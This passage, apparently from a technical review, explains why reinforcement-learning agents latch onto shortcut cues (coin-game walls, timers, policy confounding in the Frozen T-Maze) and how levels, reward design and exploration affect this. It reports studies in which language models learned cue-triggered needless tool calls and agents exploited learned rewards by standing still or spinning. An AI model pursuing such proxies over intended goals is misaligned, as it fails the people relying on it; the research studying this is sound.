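The cues with readings of 3 and 1 would still contribute 90% and 10% of the value, and both would stop learning once V matched the return. But starvation in the formal sense does not occur in a linearized network trained with squared error, because each pattern of error shrinks independently of the others. In the two-example illustration, with the same penalty on the weights, the response to the weaker feature is 0.16 whether the stronger one has strength 2 or 6. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that this independence may explain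 why some classifiers trained with squared error are more robust.

In practice, many value-learning algorithms use the network's own estimates for later states as part of the target, which is called bootstrapping. Schaul and colleagues suggest that values may then improve fastest where the estimates are already accurate, which would restore some of the advantage of whatever the network learned first.

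### Evidence from agents

No one appears to have published a direct test of gradient starvation in reinforcement learning. To run one, researchers could train agents with and without the wall and track the gradient that reaches the coin's features as the agents begin to succeed.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which simulated people with muscles learn to press buttons using vision and proprioception (the sense of where one's own limbs are). The agents relied mainly on proprioception when it made vision redundant, and used vision more when the buttons' positions varied. Starvation could explain this difference, but so could the fact that varying the positions made vision more useful.

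Yang and colleagues' experiment with language models gives a hint about the weak signal before success. The tag on factual questions led to needless searches only after the model had learned to answer those questions, with accuracy rising from about 45% to 75%. Tags suggesting computer code had no comparable effect on mathematics questions, where accuracy stayed between 45% and 50%. The researchers conclude that a model forms such shortcuts only for tools it has learned to use well.

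The formula π(1 − π) supports this only if the model has a roughly even chance of solving each mathematics question, which is when the signal is strongest. The signal would be weak if the model nearly always solved some questions and nearly never solved the others, yet the average accuracy could be the same in both cases. The meaning of the tag also mattered. Code-like tags on the factual questions, which the model did learn to answer, raised needless searches by at most 3.5 percentage points.

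### Blocking and overshadowing in animals

Psychologists found similar competition between cues in animals long before deep learning. In overshadowing, an animal learns about two cues together, such as a light and a tone before food, and then responds less to each than if it had learned about that cue alone. In blocking, it first learns that the light predicts food, then gets the light and tone together and learns little about the tone. *Stimulus-to-Stimulus Learning in RNNs with Cortical Inductive Biases* (2024) reproduces both effects in a recurrent network. The usual explanation is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, ΔV_i = k·a_i·(R − ΣV), where V_i is the prediction from cue i, a_i its salience, R the outcome and k a learning rate. All the cues share one error, so when one cue already predicts the food, little error remains for another to learn from. The rule matches gradient descent on squared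 error in a linear model if salience equals the square of the reading, so readings of 3 and 1 again give a 90 to 10 split. Animals may also shift their attention away from redundant cues. *PALMS* (2026) describes this alternative theory, by Mackintosh, and notes that salient cues seem less likely to be blocked.

### When starvation helps

Gradient starvation can also protect a network from bad cues. If an agent in the coin game learns early to recognize pits, it soon jumps at the right moments, and little training signal remains for learning to rely on the painted towers. Tachet des Combes and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why networks with enough weights to memorize their training data still do well on new data. Features common to many examples reduce the error before the network learns the peculiarities of individual ones.

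The feature a network learns first can keep it from learning others. In an example from Pezeshki and colleagues, a chess book marks the best moves with red arrows. A network that learns to follow the arrows no longer needs to learn chess to pick those moves, even though the book contains the information to learn it. Pezeshki and colleagues argue that the harm comes from failing to learn anything else, not from learning the arrows.

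An agent that learned both the coin and the wall would still respond somewhat to the coin when the two were separated. But a method that encourages a network to learn more features doesn't distinguish a neglected cause from an accidental cue. In Pezeshki and colleagues' experiments on ordinary photographs, too strong a penalty on the outputs lowered accuracy on new images of the same kind.

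## When reward penalizes the wrong cue and when it does not

An agent that has learned to run to the wall in the coin game can still learn to go for the coin if running to the wall starts to reduce its reward. For that to happen, the training levels must include conflicting examples, such as a coin on a ledge halfway along. The agent must sometimes climb onto the ledge, or it never finds out that there is anything to gain there. Running past the ledge must lower the return, and the learning update must assign that loss to the decision at the ledge, not to the agent's earlier jumps over pits.

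### Rare conflicts

Suppose that reaching the coin earns 10 points, that returns vary between rounds with a standard deviation of 3, and that the coin lies away from the wall in 2% of levels. An agent that always runs to the wall gets nothing in those levels, so it loses 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 points per round on average. The average return over n rounds has a standard error of 3/√n. The loss equals two standard errors, a common threshold for telling an effect from chance, when

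2 × 3/√n = 0.2

which gives n = 900. If the cue misled in only 0.2% of levels, it would take 90,000 rounds.

Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so it may leave even a detectable loss in place. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider training that ends within ε of the best average return, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They prove that if the proxy and true goals conflict in no more than a fraction ε of training levels, training could end with a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly in later levels and loses true reward where the goals conflict. The theorem doesn't establish whether training will end with that policy, because that depends on the network's inductive biases.

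When the researchers drew training mazes at random, the mouse went to the corner instead of the cheese until about 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. In another game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% of such exceptions was enough to correct the behavior, and Langosco and colleagues had found 2% enough in CoinRun. The difficulty of detecting the loss statistically can't by itself explain a threshold as high as 10%, because with the numbers above, the average loss at that share would be 1 point, which equals two standard errors after only 36 rounds. Much longer training made the agents in the dish game only slightly more robust.

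Abdel Sadek and colleagues then let an algorithm choose the levels. It kept those with the highest estimated regret, the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return, and trained on them more often. In the corner game, every version of this method worked when 1% of the underlying mazes were conflicting. The strongest version, which also edited levels and calculated the best possible return exactly, worked in all three games at every positive share of conflicting levels they tried, down to one in 100,000. With no conflicting levels, editing helped only if the edits could create some.

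Another option is to create the conflicts artificially. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not Believing*, trained agents on eight driving and robot-arm tasks with built-in correlations, such as heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. When the correlation broke, an ordinary agent's reward fell to between 8% and 81% of its training level, depending on the task. To fix this, they took a recorded state, replaced one variable with its value from an otherwise similar state, and used a learned model to predict what would have followed. Agents that also trained on these altered states earned between 61% and 104% of the ordinary agent's training reward when the correlation broke. However, the states were short lists of numbers in which brightness was a single entry. With images, someone would first have to find out which pixels to swap.

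### When the agent never tries the alternative

A conflicting level teaches the agent little if it fails there every time. GRPO has the same problem when every attempt at a question fails, and there it is easy to calculate how often this happens. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all K attempts fail with probability

(1 − p)^K

*I-SDPO* (2026) reports that in groups of 16 attempts, all 16 fail 18.5% of the time when each attempt has a 10% chance of success, but only 0.33% of the time when the chance is 30%. For a runner that climbs the ledge one time in a hundred, all 16 would fail in 85% of groups. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) points out that when a few attempts do succeed, the gradient depends on one or two lucky rounds and is very noisy.

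*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct attempt and a model's relative test score. This doesn't prove that the lack of signal from those problems lowered the scores, since a weaker model would also fail every attempt on more problems. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) has a comparison that is easier to interpret. Rewarded only for complete success, a video model that already solved 66.1% of mazes reached 72.9% after 1,000 training steps. On FlowFree, a puzzle about connecting dots, the same kind of reward raised the success rate from 2.4% to 2.5%.

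An algorithm that chooses levels by regret can also choose poorly when the agent rarely succeeds. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' third game, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Training levels usually have few keys and many chests, so collecting every key is a good strategy. The conflicting levels have many keys and few chests, and an agent seldom earns a high return there by chance. One version of the algorithm estimated the best possible return from the highest the agent had ever achieved. This estimate was too low on levels where the agent had never done well, so the algorithm could underestimate how much the agent still had to learn there. Its more flexible variant ended up doing worse than random selection.

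The problem can get worse as training goes on, because a policy that settles on one route visits fewer kinds of situations.

### Mistakes that cost nothing

Yang and colleagues' experiment on tool use is the clearest recent test of a mistake that reward does not penalize, though its cues are text, not images. The researchers trained a language model with 7 billion weights on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems, using GRPO with eight attempts per question and a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. In each run, they attached one cue to every question of one kind. Three cues suggested searching: the web-index label described earlier, a reference tag, and an instruction to put the final answer between markers. Three others suggested computer code. The researchers then posed every test question with and without the cue to measure how much the cue alone changed tool use.

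The table shows the increase in needless searches, in percentage points, when a mathematics problem contained a cue that the model had seen on factual questions. The last column is for models trained with an additional penalty.

| Cue in training | Harder mathematics | School mathematics | With the penalty (harder, school) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | +19.9 | +39.2 | 0.0, 0.0 |
| Answer-format instruction | +21.7 | +9.5 | 0.0, +0.3 |
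| Reference tag | +7.7 | +20.1 | +0.2, +0.1 |

In models trained without any cue, the same additions raised searching by at most 1.8 points. The shortcut also depended on how well the model could do the task. When the researchers moved the search-like cues to the mathematics problems, where the model made little progress, the model did not start running needless code on factual questions. That makes sense if a cue gains influence only through tool calls that lead to reward.

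Most needless searches did not harm the answer, but some did. Accuracy on school mathematics was 81.6% with the answer-format instruction and 93.4% without it. Training could not have corrected this drop, because no mathematics problem in training included the instruction.

Yang and colleagues also varied how reliably the answer-format instruction went with factual questions. When 80% of the training questions with the instruction were factual and the rest were mathematical, the instruction still added 11.7 points of needless searching on the harder problems. At 70%, it added 0.0 points. At 60% and 50%, it added 1.4 and 2.1 points, which is about the size of the differences among models never trained with a cue. So the model still learned the shortcut when one example in five conflicted with it, probably because it seldom lost reward for a needless search. Each condition had only one training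 run, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

The penalty subtracted half a point for each tool call that a second language model judged unnecessary. This removed nearly all the needless searches, and accuracy on the problems with cues rose in all six comparisons. Training still contained no mathematics problems with a search-like cue, but some of the factual questions were probably easy enough to answer from memory. Searching on those now lost half a point, so searching was no longer always the best response to the cue. However, Yang and colleagues report the penalized models' results only on mathematics, so the models may simply have become less likely to search on any question.

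*Visionary-R1* (2025) reports that a model trained with GRPO to answer questions about pictures learned to ignore the pictures and rely on patterns in the wording. This still produced correct answers on simple training questions, so the reward did not penalize it. As a remedy, the paper adds a reward for describing the image before answering.

An old preference can also survive because nothing penalizes it. In Brown and Young's mazes, agents trained on two goal objects in succession kept valuing the features of the first even when the second had none of them. The second-stage mazes held only the new goal, so the agents never had a chance to pursue the old one and be penalized for it. When the two goals shared a feature, such as shape, the agents valued the second goal's other feature much less than they otherwise would have. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation, because the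 shared feature already led the agents to the reward.

### Tracing the loss to a decision

The loss of 0.2 points in the coin game is an average over all levels, most of which have no ledge. At a ledge, the two choices differ by 10 points, more than three standard deviations. Nine hundred rounds include about 18 levels with a ledge, and if the runner tries both routes, a few of these should be enough to show which is better. The advantage compares choices within the same situation, so it can be far more sensitive to this difference than the average return is.

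The average push towards climbing still depends on how often the runner climbs. Suppose it runs past the ledge 99% of the time. The value of the situation is 0.1 points, so running past has an advantage of −0.1 and climbing has one of +9.9. By the formula from the previous section, the average push towards climbing is 10 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.1, compared with 2.5 at even odds. If the value function did not detect the ledge and predicted 9.8 points there, each failure would have an advantage of −9.8 instead of −0.1, but this would add noise without changing the average push.

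Delay makes the noise worse. The simplest policy gradient methods multiply every action in a round by the same final return, so a perfectly good jump before the ledge shares the blame for the missing coin. PPO and similar methods usually look at how expectations change from one step to the next:

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

They then estimate the advantage of an action by adding up the surprises δ from that step on, multiplying each by (γλ)^k, where k is the number of steps since the action. λ is often about 0.95. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses this idea to explain why a single reward at the end of a text can train a language model well, since the advantages turn that reward into a signal for every step.

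If the value function is accurate, the expected return drops as soon as the runner passes the ledge, so the penalty is assigned to the right decision. But the value function may also have learned to rely on the wall, in which case it keeps predicting reward until the runner reaches the wall and gets none. If that happens 40 steps after the ledge, with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the prediction error has a weight of 0.94^40 at the ledge, or less than 9%. Most of the penalty is assigned to the steps just before the wall. When the policy and the value function rely on the same cue, the value function has to learn to predict a lower return after the runner passes the ledge before the policy can get a clear signal.

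### Is sparse reward to blame?

One possible remedy for these difficulties is to replace the sparse reward at the end with dense reward, meaning feedback at most steps, and there is some evidence that this helps. *SA-VLA* (2026) compared the two for a robot policy that takes images and instructions, in tests that changed the spatial arrangement. Dense reward for intermediate progress made learning faster and smoother, including in tests with no further training on the new arrangements. The paper attributes this to better credit assignment.

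Dense reward also helps agents find relevant features in clutter. *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* (2021) found that with dense reward, learning to predict the reward was enough to produce good features despite distractors. With sparse reward, agents did well when they also learned to reconstruct the relevant parts of the image. *Make the Pertinent Salient* (2024) got good results with a similar method on robot tasks that rewarded only success. *Gaze on the Prize* (2025) uses differences in return to direct an agent's visual attention, and relies on dense reward to make those differences informative. However, its tests placed clutter at random positions, so the clutter did not predict reward as the wall does.

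Sparse reward doesn't always lead to a worse policy. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent rotates a crystal to a target orientation. One version earned reward for each turn based on the turn's direction and size. The other lost 1 point per step whatever it did and gained 100 at the target. The second version learned more slowly but performed as well by the end of training.

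Some dense rewards don't help against shortcuts. If the designers of the coin game added a small reward for every step towards the coin, agents in the usual levels would receive it on exactly the same steps as a reward for moving right. The added reward therefore couldn't distinguish the coin from the wall. The Sonic agents earned reward for progress to the right throughout each level and still relied on the timer.

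The two rewards differ once the coin is on a ledge. Suppose the ledge is 50 steps along a level of 100 steps, the coin gives 10 points, and each step to the right gives 0.3. Ignoring discounting, the runner gets 10 + 15 = 25 points if it takes the coin and ends the round. It gets 30 if it runs to the wall, so the dense reward makes this shortcut the best policy.

There is a standard way to add dense reward without changing which policy is best, called potential-based shaping. The designers choose a potential Φ for every situation, such as closeness to the goal, and pay the agent for changes in it:

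F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next situation. Over a whole round these payments cancel, except for the starting potential, which the agent can't affect, and the final one, which the designers set to zero. In the example, a potential of 0.3 points per step of distance travelled would therefore be taken back when the round ended, leaving 10 points for the coin and 0 for the wall. Along the way, though, it would still reward the runner for passing the ledge. A potential based on closeness to the coin would penalize passing the ledge immediately.

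In *From Sparse to Dense*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2025) used closeness to the goal as the potential and varied when agents received the resulting dense reward. In robot-arm and 3D navigation tasks, agents that switched from sparse to dense reward succeeded more often than agents that received only one kind or switched from dense to sparse. The researchers suggest that early free exploration gives agents a better starting point for learning from dense reward. If so, dense reward from the beginning can limit exploration too early.

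When engineers learn a dense reward from people's comparisons of behaviour, the learned reward function may itself reward the shortcut. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) tests this in small grid worlds. In several of the tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and calms when it stops. In examples where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, calm water coincides with success. A reward function that gives high reward for calm water rewards the agent for standing still anywhere. The agent can then encounter any number of cases where the water is calm but the goal hasn't been reached, without losing any of the reward it trains on.

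In other tasks, the cue matched the goal in 90% of the training cases. Chen and colleagues found that standard reward learning often settled on the cue in some of its five runs but not in others. In a task with a lava barrier, its average true return was 8.7, with a standard deviation of 12.8. Choosing more informative comparisons raised the average to 17.7 and reduced the standard deviation to 2.0, although the researchers consider the statistical evidence for their method fairly weak.

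*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes a robot arm meant to reach for a target. The learned reward function also received joint angles and speeds as inputs, though these had no effect on the true reward. It learned to reward a larger vertical distance from the target, and the arm trained on it folded up and spun. Removing the irrelevant inputs greatly improved performance.

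Sparse reward therefore makes correction slow and noisy, but it does not by itself cause the shortcut. More frequent feedback helps against a shortcut only if, in situations the agent visits, following the cue produces different feedback from following the cause.

### Why values need more information than actions

Accurate value estimates make it easier to trace a loss to a decision, but learning them can lead an agent to rely on level-specific cues. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, explain this with two levels of the game Ninja. Both levels start with the same arrangement of platforms and bombs, and the agent should move right in both. A trained agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50. With 10 points at the goal and γ = 0.99, the opening image is worth about 7.9 points in the short level and 6.1 in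 the long one.

The two images don't differ in any way that matters for choosing an action, so a network can predict their different values only from something like the background, which is black in one level and blue in the other. In many agents, the policy and the value function share most of their layers, so training the value function builds background features that the policy can also use.

Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels. Agents trained on more levels predicted values less accurately but scored higher on new levels. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because training on more levels would make values harder to memorize and policies more general even if the policy and value function shared nothing.

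Their comparison of network designs is more convincing. They put the value function in a separate network and trained the policy network to predict advantages as well as choose actions. An advantage compares actions within a situation, so it depends much less on the level's length. Across 16 games, on a scale where PPO scores 100, this design scored 162 on new levels. A method that periodically trains the policy network on values scored 152 on new levels, though it did better on the training levels (145 against 131). In a test on four games, a version of their design that predicted values instead of advantages also did worse on new levels.

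The next experiment added a penalty that made it hard to tell from the policy's features which of two images came earlier in a round. This discourages features that carry the kind of information a clock provides. The penalty raised the score only from 162 to 164, much less than the variation between runs.

Removing value learning from the policy network may make it harder to learn good features from images. Raileanu and Fergus argue that the policy gradient alone is too sparse and noisy for this, and cite earlier experiments in which agents with two fully separate networks barely learned. However, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) found in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* that separating the two networks was enough to improve PPO's scores on both training and new levels. The separated version also outperformed a shared network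 with four times as many weights.

Garcin and colleagues also measured what each network had learned. Compared with a shared network's features, the separate value function's features carried 35% more information about which training level the agent was in, and the policy's carried 20% less. They prove that the generalization gap is at most

√( (2D²/m) · I )

where m is the number of training levels, I is the information that the policy's features carry about the level, and D is twice the largest possible return. With returns of up to 10 points and 200 levels, the limit is about 4.6 points if the features identify the level completely, and zero if they reveal nothing about it.

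However, Garcin and colleagues found that training a policy network on values improved performance when each update drew on a large and varied batch of experience, probably because the network then learned what makes a situation valuable in many levels. With small batches, the extra training mostly added information about individual levels to the network.

The value function still influenced the policy when the two shared no weights. After the separation, agents collected images that carried more information about value. The only remaining link was the advantage estimate, which depends on the predicted values. Garcin and colleagues conclude that these estimates bias the policy towards situations that help the value function learn, which changes the images both networks learn from next.

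## Correlations that the agent's own behaviour creates

In level 7 of the coin game, a clock reading of 12 is a reliable cue to jump only because the runner always reaches the first pit at 12 seconds. If the runner moved left and right at random, it would reach the pit at a different time in every round, and the clock would be a poor guide to its position. The correlation therefore appears only once the agent has settled on a way of playing.

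In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding. In statistics, a confounder is a common cause that makes two things correlated. Here the policy is the confounder, because it affects both what the agent has already done and what it will see next. Early in training, the agent tries many actions and follows different trajectories (sequences of situations and actions). As the policy settles, the trajectories become more alike, and a feature that was uninformative when the agent acted randomly can become a reliable sign of what to do.

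### A maze with a signal at the start

The main example in *Bad Habits* is a small grid world called the Frozen T-Maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and then has to travel right, to the goal of the same colour. It gains 1 point for reaching the correct goal, loses 1 point for reaching the wrong one, and loses 0.1 for every step. The agent sees its location at every step but the signal only at the start, so its network also receives a record of recent observations.

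At first the agent wanders and its location is unrelated to the signal, so it has to use the remembered colour to choose the right goal at the far end. Then it finds a short route to each goal, and immediately takes the upper route if the signal is green or the lower route if it is purple. From then on, being on the upper route implies that the signal was green. The agent can choose its goal from its location alone, and its return doesn't fall if the network stops using the signal after the first step. This works only because the two routes don't overlap, since the agent would still need the signal in any cell they shared.

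To expose the habit, the researchers put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slip from the upper route to the lower one or vice versa. The agent could have made the same move in the original maze by taking two steps down or up. An agent that relies only on its location and slips after a green signal now goes to the purple goal and gets −1 instead of +1.

Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO and tested them in both mazes throughout training. The average return rose in both at first. Once the agents committed to particular routes, it fell in the icy maze but not in the original. The paper plots these returns without stating the final values.

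The researchers also tested whether the agents had stopped using the signal by swapping the remembered colour for the other one, leaving the rest of the input unchanged, and measuring how much the action probabilities changed. Before training, the swap had almost no effect. After 10,000 steps it had a large effect in the top right of the maze, near the goals. That effect had weakened by 30,000 steps and disappeared by 100,000, while the effect at the start of the maze had grown. The agents had therefore learned to use the signal near the goals and later lost that ability, so the failure on ice wasn't because the network could never remember the colour.

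### Enough information everywhere, or only on the usual route

A state representation, in this theory, is a choice of which variables to keep and which to ignore. It is sufficient everywhere if the variables it keeps predict the reward and their own next values as well as the full state does, whatever the agent has done before. Suau and colleagues call such a representation Markov. If Φ(s) stands for the variables kept in state s, the conditions are

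R(s, a) = R(Φ(s), a)

P(Φ(s′) | s, a) = P(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a)

for every state s, every action a and every next state s′. In the maze, the smallest representation that meets them consists of the signal and the current location.

A representation is π-Markov if the same equations hold for the states that policy π visits and the actions it takes there, even if they fail everywhere else. In the extreme case of a policy that never leaves the start, the situation and the reward are always the same, so the representation needs no variables.

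That policy is useless, but an optimal policy can also make a variable redundant. In the maze, an optimal policy acts on the signal in its first step, which in effect copies the signal into the agent's location. After that, the location and the signal contain the same information, so one of them is redundant. A policy that moves at random doesn't copy the signal this way, so both variables remain necessary.

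Suau and colleagues define confounding using the do-operator from causal theory, which represents setting a variable by intervention rather than observing its value. A policy confounds a representation if observing the representation's variables and setting them lead to different predictions of the reward or the next state. For example, under the optimal policy, an agent observed at the green goal always earns +1, because it went there after a green signal, but it could earn +1 or −1 if someone placed it there. The researchers prove that confounding is present whenever a policy makes it possible to drop a variable from a minimal representation.

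A policy can also make an irrelevant variable sufficient, which is the researchers' explanation for the Sonic agent's use of the on-screen timer.

These results show that an agent can drop the signal without losing return, but not that it will. The first version of *Bad Habits* suggests that agents drop a variable if keeping it takes extra "effort", but does not define effort in a measurable way.

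### How often the agent leaves its route

Suau and colleagues used two other grid worlds. In Key2Door, the agent collects a key at one end of a corridor and opens a door at the other. It can't see whether it has the key, but if it always fetches the key first, being near the door means it has the key. The test starts the agent near the door without the key. In Diversion, the agent sees its column and row. The best route stays in the top row, so the agent can ignore the row until a sign forces it into the bottom one. The agent sees everything it needs in Diversion, so policy confounding doesn't depend on hidden information.

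PPO agents failed the altered versions of all three environments, while DQN agents kept doing well long after they had found the best policy. PPO is on-policy, so it learns only from what its current policy has just done. DQN is off-policy and learns action values from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that still contains trajectories from earlier policies.

The buffer has to be large enough to keep those trajectories. In the Frozen T-Maze, DQN agents that stored 100,000 experiences passed the test, and agents that kept only the last 10,000 got worse at it. The labels on the plot of these results in Suau's thesis are 20,000 and 200 instead, so it is unclear how small a buffer has to be before performance declines.

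Random actions helped in some cases. DQN agents with a small buffer still coped with the ice when they kept taking 10% of their actions at random, and so did PPO agents when random moves replaced 20% of their actions. The same amounts of noise improved results in Diversion but didn't solve Key2Door.

Numbers in a later paper, *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025), suggest why. Suau uses a version of Key2Door in which the agent can see whether it has the key, and calculates how often an agent next to the door lacks it. The last two columns give the advantage of moving right, towards the door, for an agent whose value function uses only the location.

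| Share of best actions | Agent next to the door without the key | Advantage of moving right without the key | Advantage of moving right with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.8% | −0.695 | +0.305 |
| 70% | 1.8% | −0.960 | +0.040 |
| 90% | under 0.1% | −0.994 | +0.006 |

With two possible actions, an agent that knows the best policy but takes 20% of its actions at random still takes the best action 90% of the time. It then arrives without the key less than once in a thousand visits. The PPO agents in the original experiments learned from batches of 32 steps, so nearly all their batches would have contained no such case. But in Diversion, a single wrong move can put the agent in the bottom row. The amount of randomness is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent will learn a habit. A better one is how often the agent reaches situations where the habit and the true rule require different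 actions.

Each remedy has a drawback. Exploration can be dangerous for a robot outside a simulator, and memory limits the size of a replay buffer. Enough noise can also change which policy is best, since an agent that often stumbles should keep further from a cliff.

### Large updates from ordinary successes

The table also helps explain how an agent can stop using a variable it has already learned to use. Some policy gradient methods multiply each update by the return that followed the action (an estimate of its Q-value) rather than by the advantage. In Key2Door, when the agent is next to the door, the update for moving right then has a weight of 1 if the agent has the key and 0 if it doesn't. Even a routine success strengthens the tendency to move right there with full weight, while a failure without the key produces no update.

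With advantages, the failure has a large negative weight, and the ordinary success has less and less weight as it becomes routine. Suau proves that the advantage equals

(1 − P) · (Q − Q̃)

where P is the probability of this particular state and action among all those with the same representation, Q is its expected return, and Q̃ is the average expected return of the others. Common cases have a P close to 1, so their updates shrink.

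Subtracting the value doesn't change the average policy gradient, so it helps only because the gradient is estimated from limited samples. Consistent with this, larger batches improved the agents trained on Q-values in Key2Door and Diversion, but had little effect in the Frozen T-Maze. Agents trained with advantages did well in the altered versions of all three environments, while agents trained with Q-values did badly.

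This seems to contradict the earlier experiments, in which PPO failed even though it uses advantages. Suau attributes the failure to most versions of PPO rescaling the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which undoes the shrinking. In Key2Door, agents trained with this rescaling failed the test, and agents trained without it passed.

More varied routes may also have contributed to the improvement. In the Frozen T-Maze, agents trained on Q-values ended up always taking the upper route after a green signal and the lower one after a purple signal. Agents trained with advantages kept varying their routes, so their location never became a perfect substitute for the signal. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this variety from that of reweighting rare cases. Suau also draws no conclusion about more complex environments and doesn't claim that advantages guarantee a causal representation.

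### Built into the levels or made by the policy

The wall behind the coin is a different kind of cue, because every coin in the 200 training levels is in front of a wall however the agent acts. We can tell the two kinds apart by letting an agent act at random in its training levels and checking whether the correlation remains. More varied behaviour can break a correlation only if the policy helped to create it.

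Some correlations depend on both the training levels and the agent's policy. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a cross-shaped world with the goal at the centre. Each of the four training levels has its own background colour and starts the agent on a different arm. An agent that goes straight to the goal sees each colour with only one arm, so the colour perfectly predicts which way to move. An agent that visits all four arms in every level sees all 16 combinations of colour and arm, so the colour no longer predicts the direction.

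PPO agents solved all four training levels but failed on a white background. Agents that had learned from all the arms of the same four levels did much better on that background. Wider experience of the same levels can therefore partly replace extra levels, provided that the cue predicts the right action only on the usual routes.

Exploration can also help simply by teaching the agent about more of its environment. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in a 5-by-5 grid, always from the same corner, and tested them from another corner. The agents stored a separate value for every cell and action, so they had no features to confuse. All of them learned the best route from the training corner. Those that explored by taking occasional random actions often did badly from the new corner because they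 had learned too little about the cells off their route. Those that deliberately tried actions they had seldom taken reliably found the best route from there too. Better test results after more exploration therefore do not prove that an agent has stopped relying on a cue.

Jiang and colleagues then built EDE, a method for image-based games. It trains several value estimators and sends the agent to situations where they disagree because the agent has too little experience there. EDE was the first method based purely on learned values to match the best results on Procgen, the set of 16 games that Cobbe and colleagues introduced, and on Crafter, a survival game.

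More exploration isn't always better, though. Weltevrede and colleagues note that an exploring agent often visits situations without finding out what its own policy would earn from there, so the values it learns for them can be wrong. The network may then pick up new false cues to fit those wrong values. Their alternative, Explore-Go, begins each training round with a random number of exploratory steps, then starts an ordinary round from wherever the agent ends up. The agent learns only from what happens after the exploratory steps.

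The researchers compared exploring throughout training with Explore-Go in a world of four connected rooms, with 200 training levels and 200 new ones. DQN agents that explored throughout training, using one component of EDE, covered more of the possible situations and actions than the Explore-Go agents. But they estimated values less accurately and did worse on the new levels. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of value errors. Explore-Go also discards part of the agent's experience and needs a second, exploring agent when combined with PPO. Most of its tests involved reaching a particular place or position.

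### Is it a mistake to ignore redundant information?

An agent that ignores the signal after its first step loses no reward in the original maze. Suau and colleagues accept that such habits can be useful when memory, computing power or data are limited. The resources a habit saves in every round may outweigh an occasional failure.

In the Frozen T-Maze, however, the agent gains no return by dropping the signal. If ice made it slip in one round out of a hundred, a policy based on location alone would lose an average of 0.02 points per round. A shortage of capacity also seems unlikely, since the network had two layers of 128 units and had already learned to use the signal near the goals.

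The condition that nothing changes also applies to the agent's own behaviour. Suau and colleagues cite earlier work in which well-trained simulated robots failed when they started from body positions that their own policies would not have produced. The physics and the task were the same, and only the path to the starting position was different. Suau and colleagues also hypothesise, but don't test, that confounding early in training may keep the policy from improving further, so a habit could reduce the agent's reward even in an unchanged environment.

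A similar loop can occur without any change to a network's weights. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) studies language-model agents that store records of past tasks and consult them later. If such an agent acts on a false correlation, it can later treat the record of that action as evidence for repeating it.

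## Whether larger networks rely on the cue more or less

The Frozen T-Maze agents dropped the signal even though their networks had the capacity to keep it. A large network can usually fit its training data in many ways, so whether it relies on the cue depends on which solution training finds. Overparameterization (having more parameters than the training data require) made networks depend less on false cues in some experiments and more in others.

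### The smallest weights that fit

In a linear model with more weights than training examples, infinitely many settings of the weights fit every example exactly. With squared error, each step of gradient descent adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so weights that start at zero remain a combination of those inputs. Only one such combination fits all the examples. Any other solution is this one plus a component at right angles to every training input, which makes the weights larger without changing the output on the training data. Gradient descent from zero therefore finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, called the minimum-norm solution.

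This is an example of implicit regularization, a preference among equally good solutions that comes from the training procedure or architecture rather than an explicit penalty. Song and colleagues hoped it would steer agents away from level-specific cues. Something similar happens with cross-entropy, although the weights never stop growing. If a linear classifier can separate the labels, the direction of its weights approaches that of the maximum-margin solution, the smallest weights that give every example an output of at least 1 on the correct side.

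Whether small weights favour the cause or the cue depends on the data. Suppose the cause is +1 for one label and −1 for the other, and the cue is +3 or −3. If their signs always agree, the model can output 1 by putting a weight of 1 on the cause or 1/3 on the cue. The solution with the smallest sum of squared weights puts 0.1 on the cause and 0.3 on the cue, so the cue supplies 90% of the output.

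Now add one example in which the cause reads +1, the cue reads −3 and the right output is +1. The weights have to satisfy

w_cause + 3·w_cue ≥ 1 and w_cause − 3·w_cue ≥ 1

and the smallest solution is 1 for the cause and 0 for the cue. One exception among a million examples would be enough. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use this kind of example to pose a puzzle, because real networks often rely on cues that have many exceptions.

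Part of the answer is that a large network can memorize exceptions. We can model this by giving each example a private reading that is 1 for that example and 0 for all the others. Suppose the cause and the cue each read +1 or −1, and the cue is wrong in 5 of 100 examples. Correcting a wrong output from −1 to +1 takes a private weight of 2, which adds 4 to the sum of squared weights.

| Cause misread | Sum of squares, cause alone | Sum of squares, cue alone | Smallest solution: weight on the cause | Smallest solution: weight on the cue |
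|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 21 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| In 20 of 100 examples | 81 | 21 | 0.16 | 0.80 |

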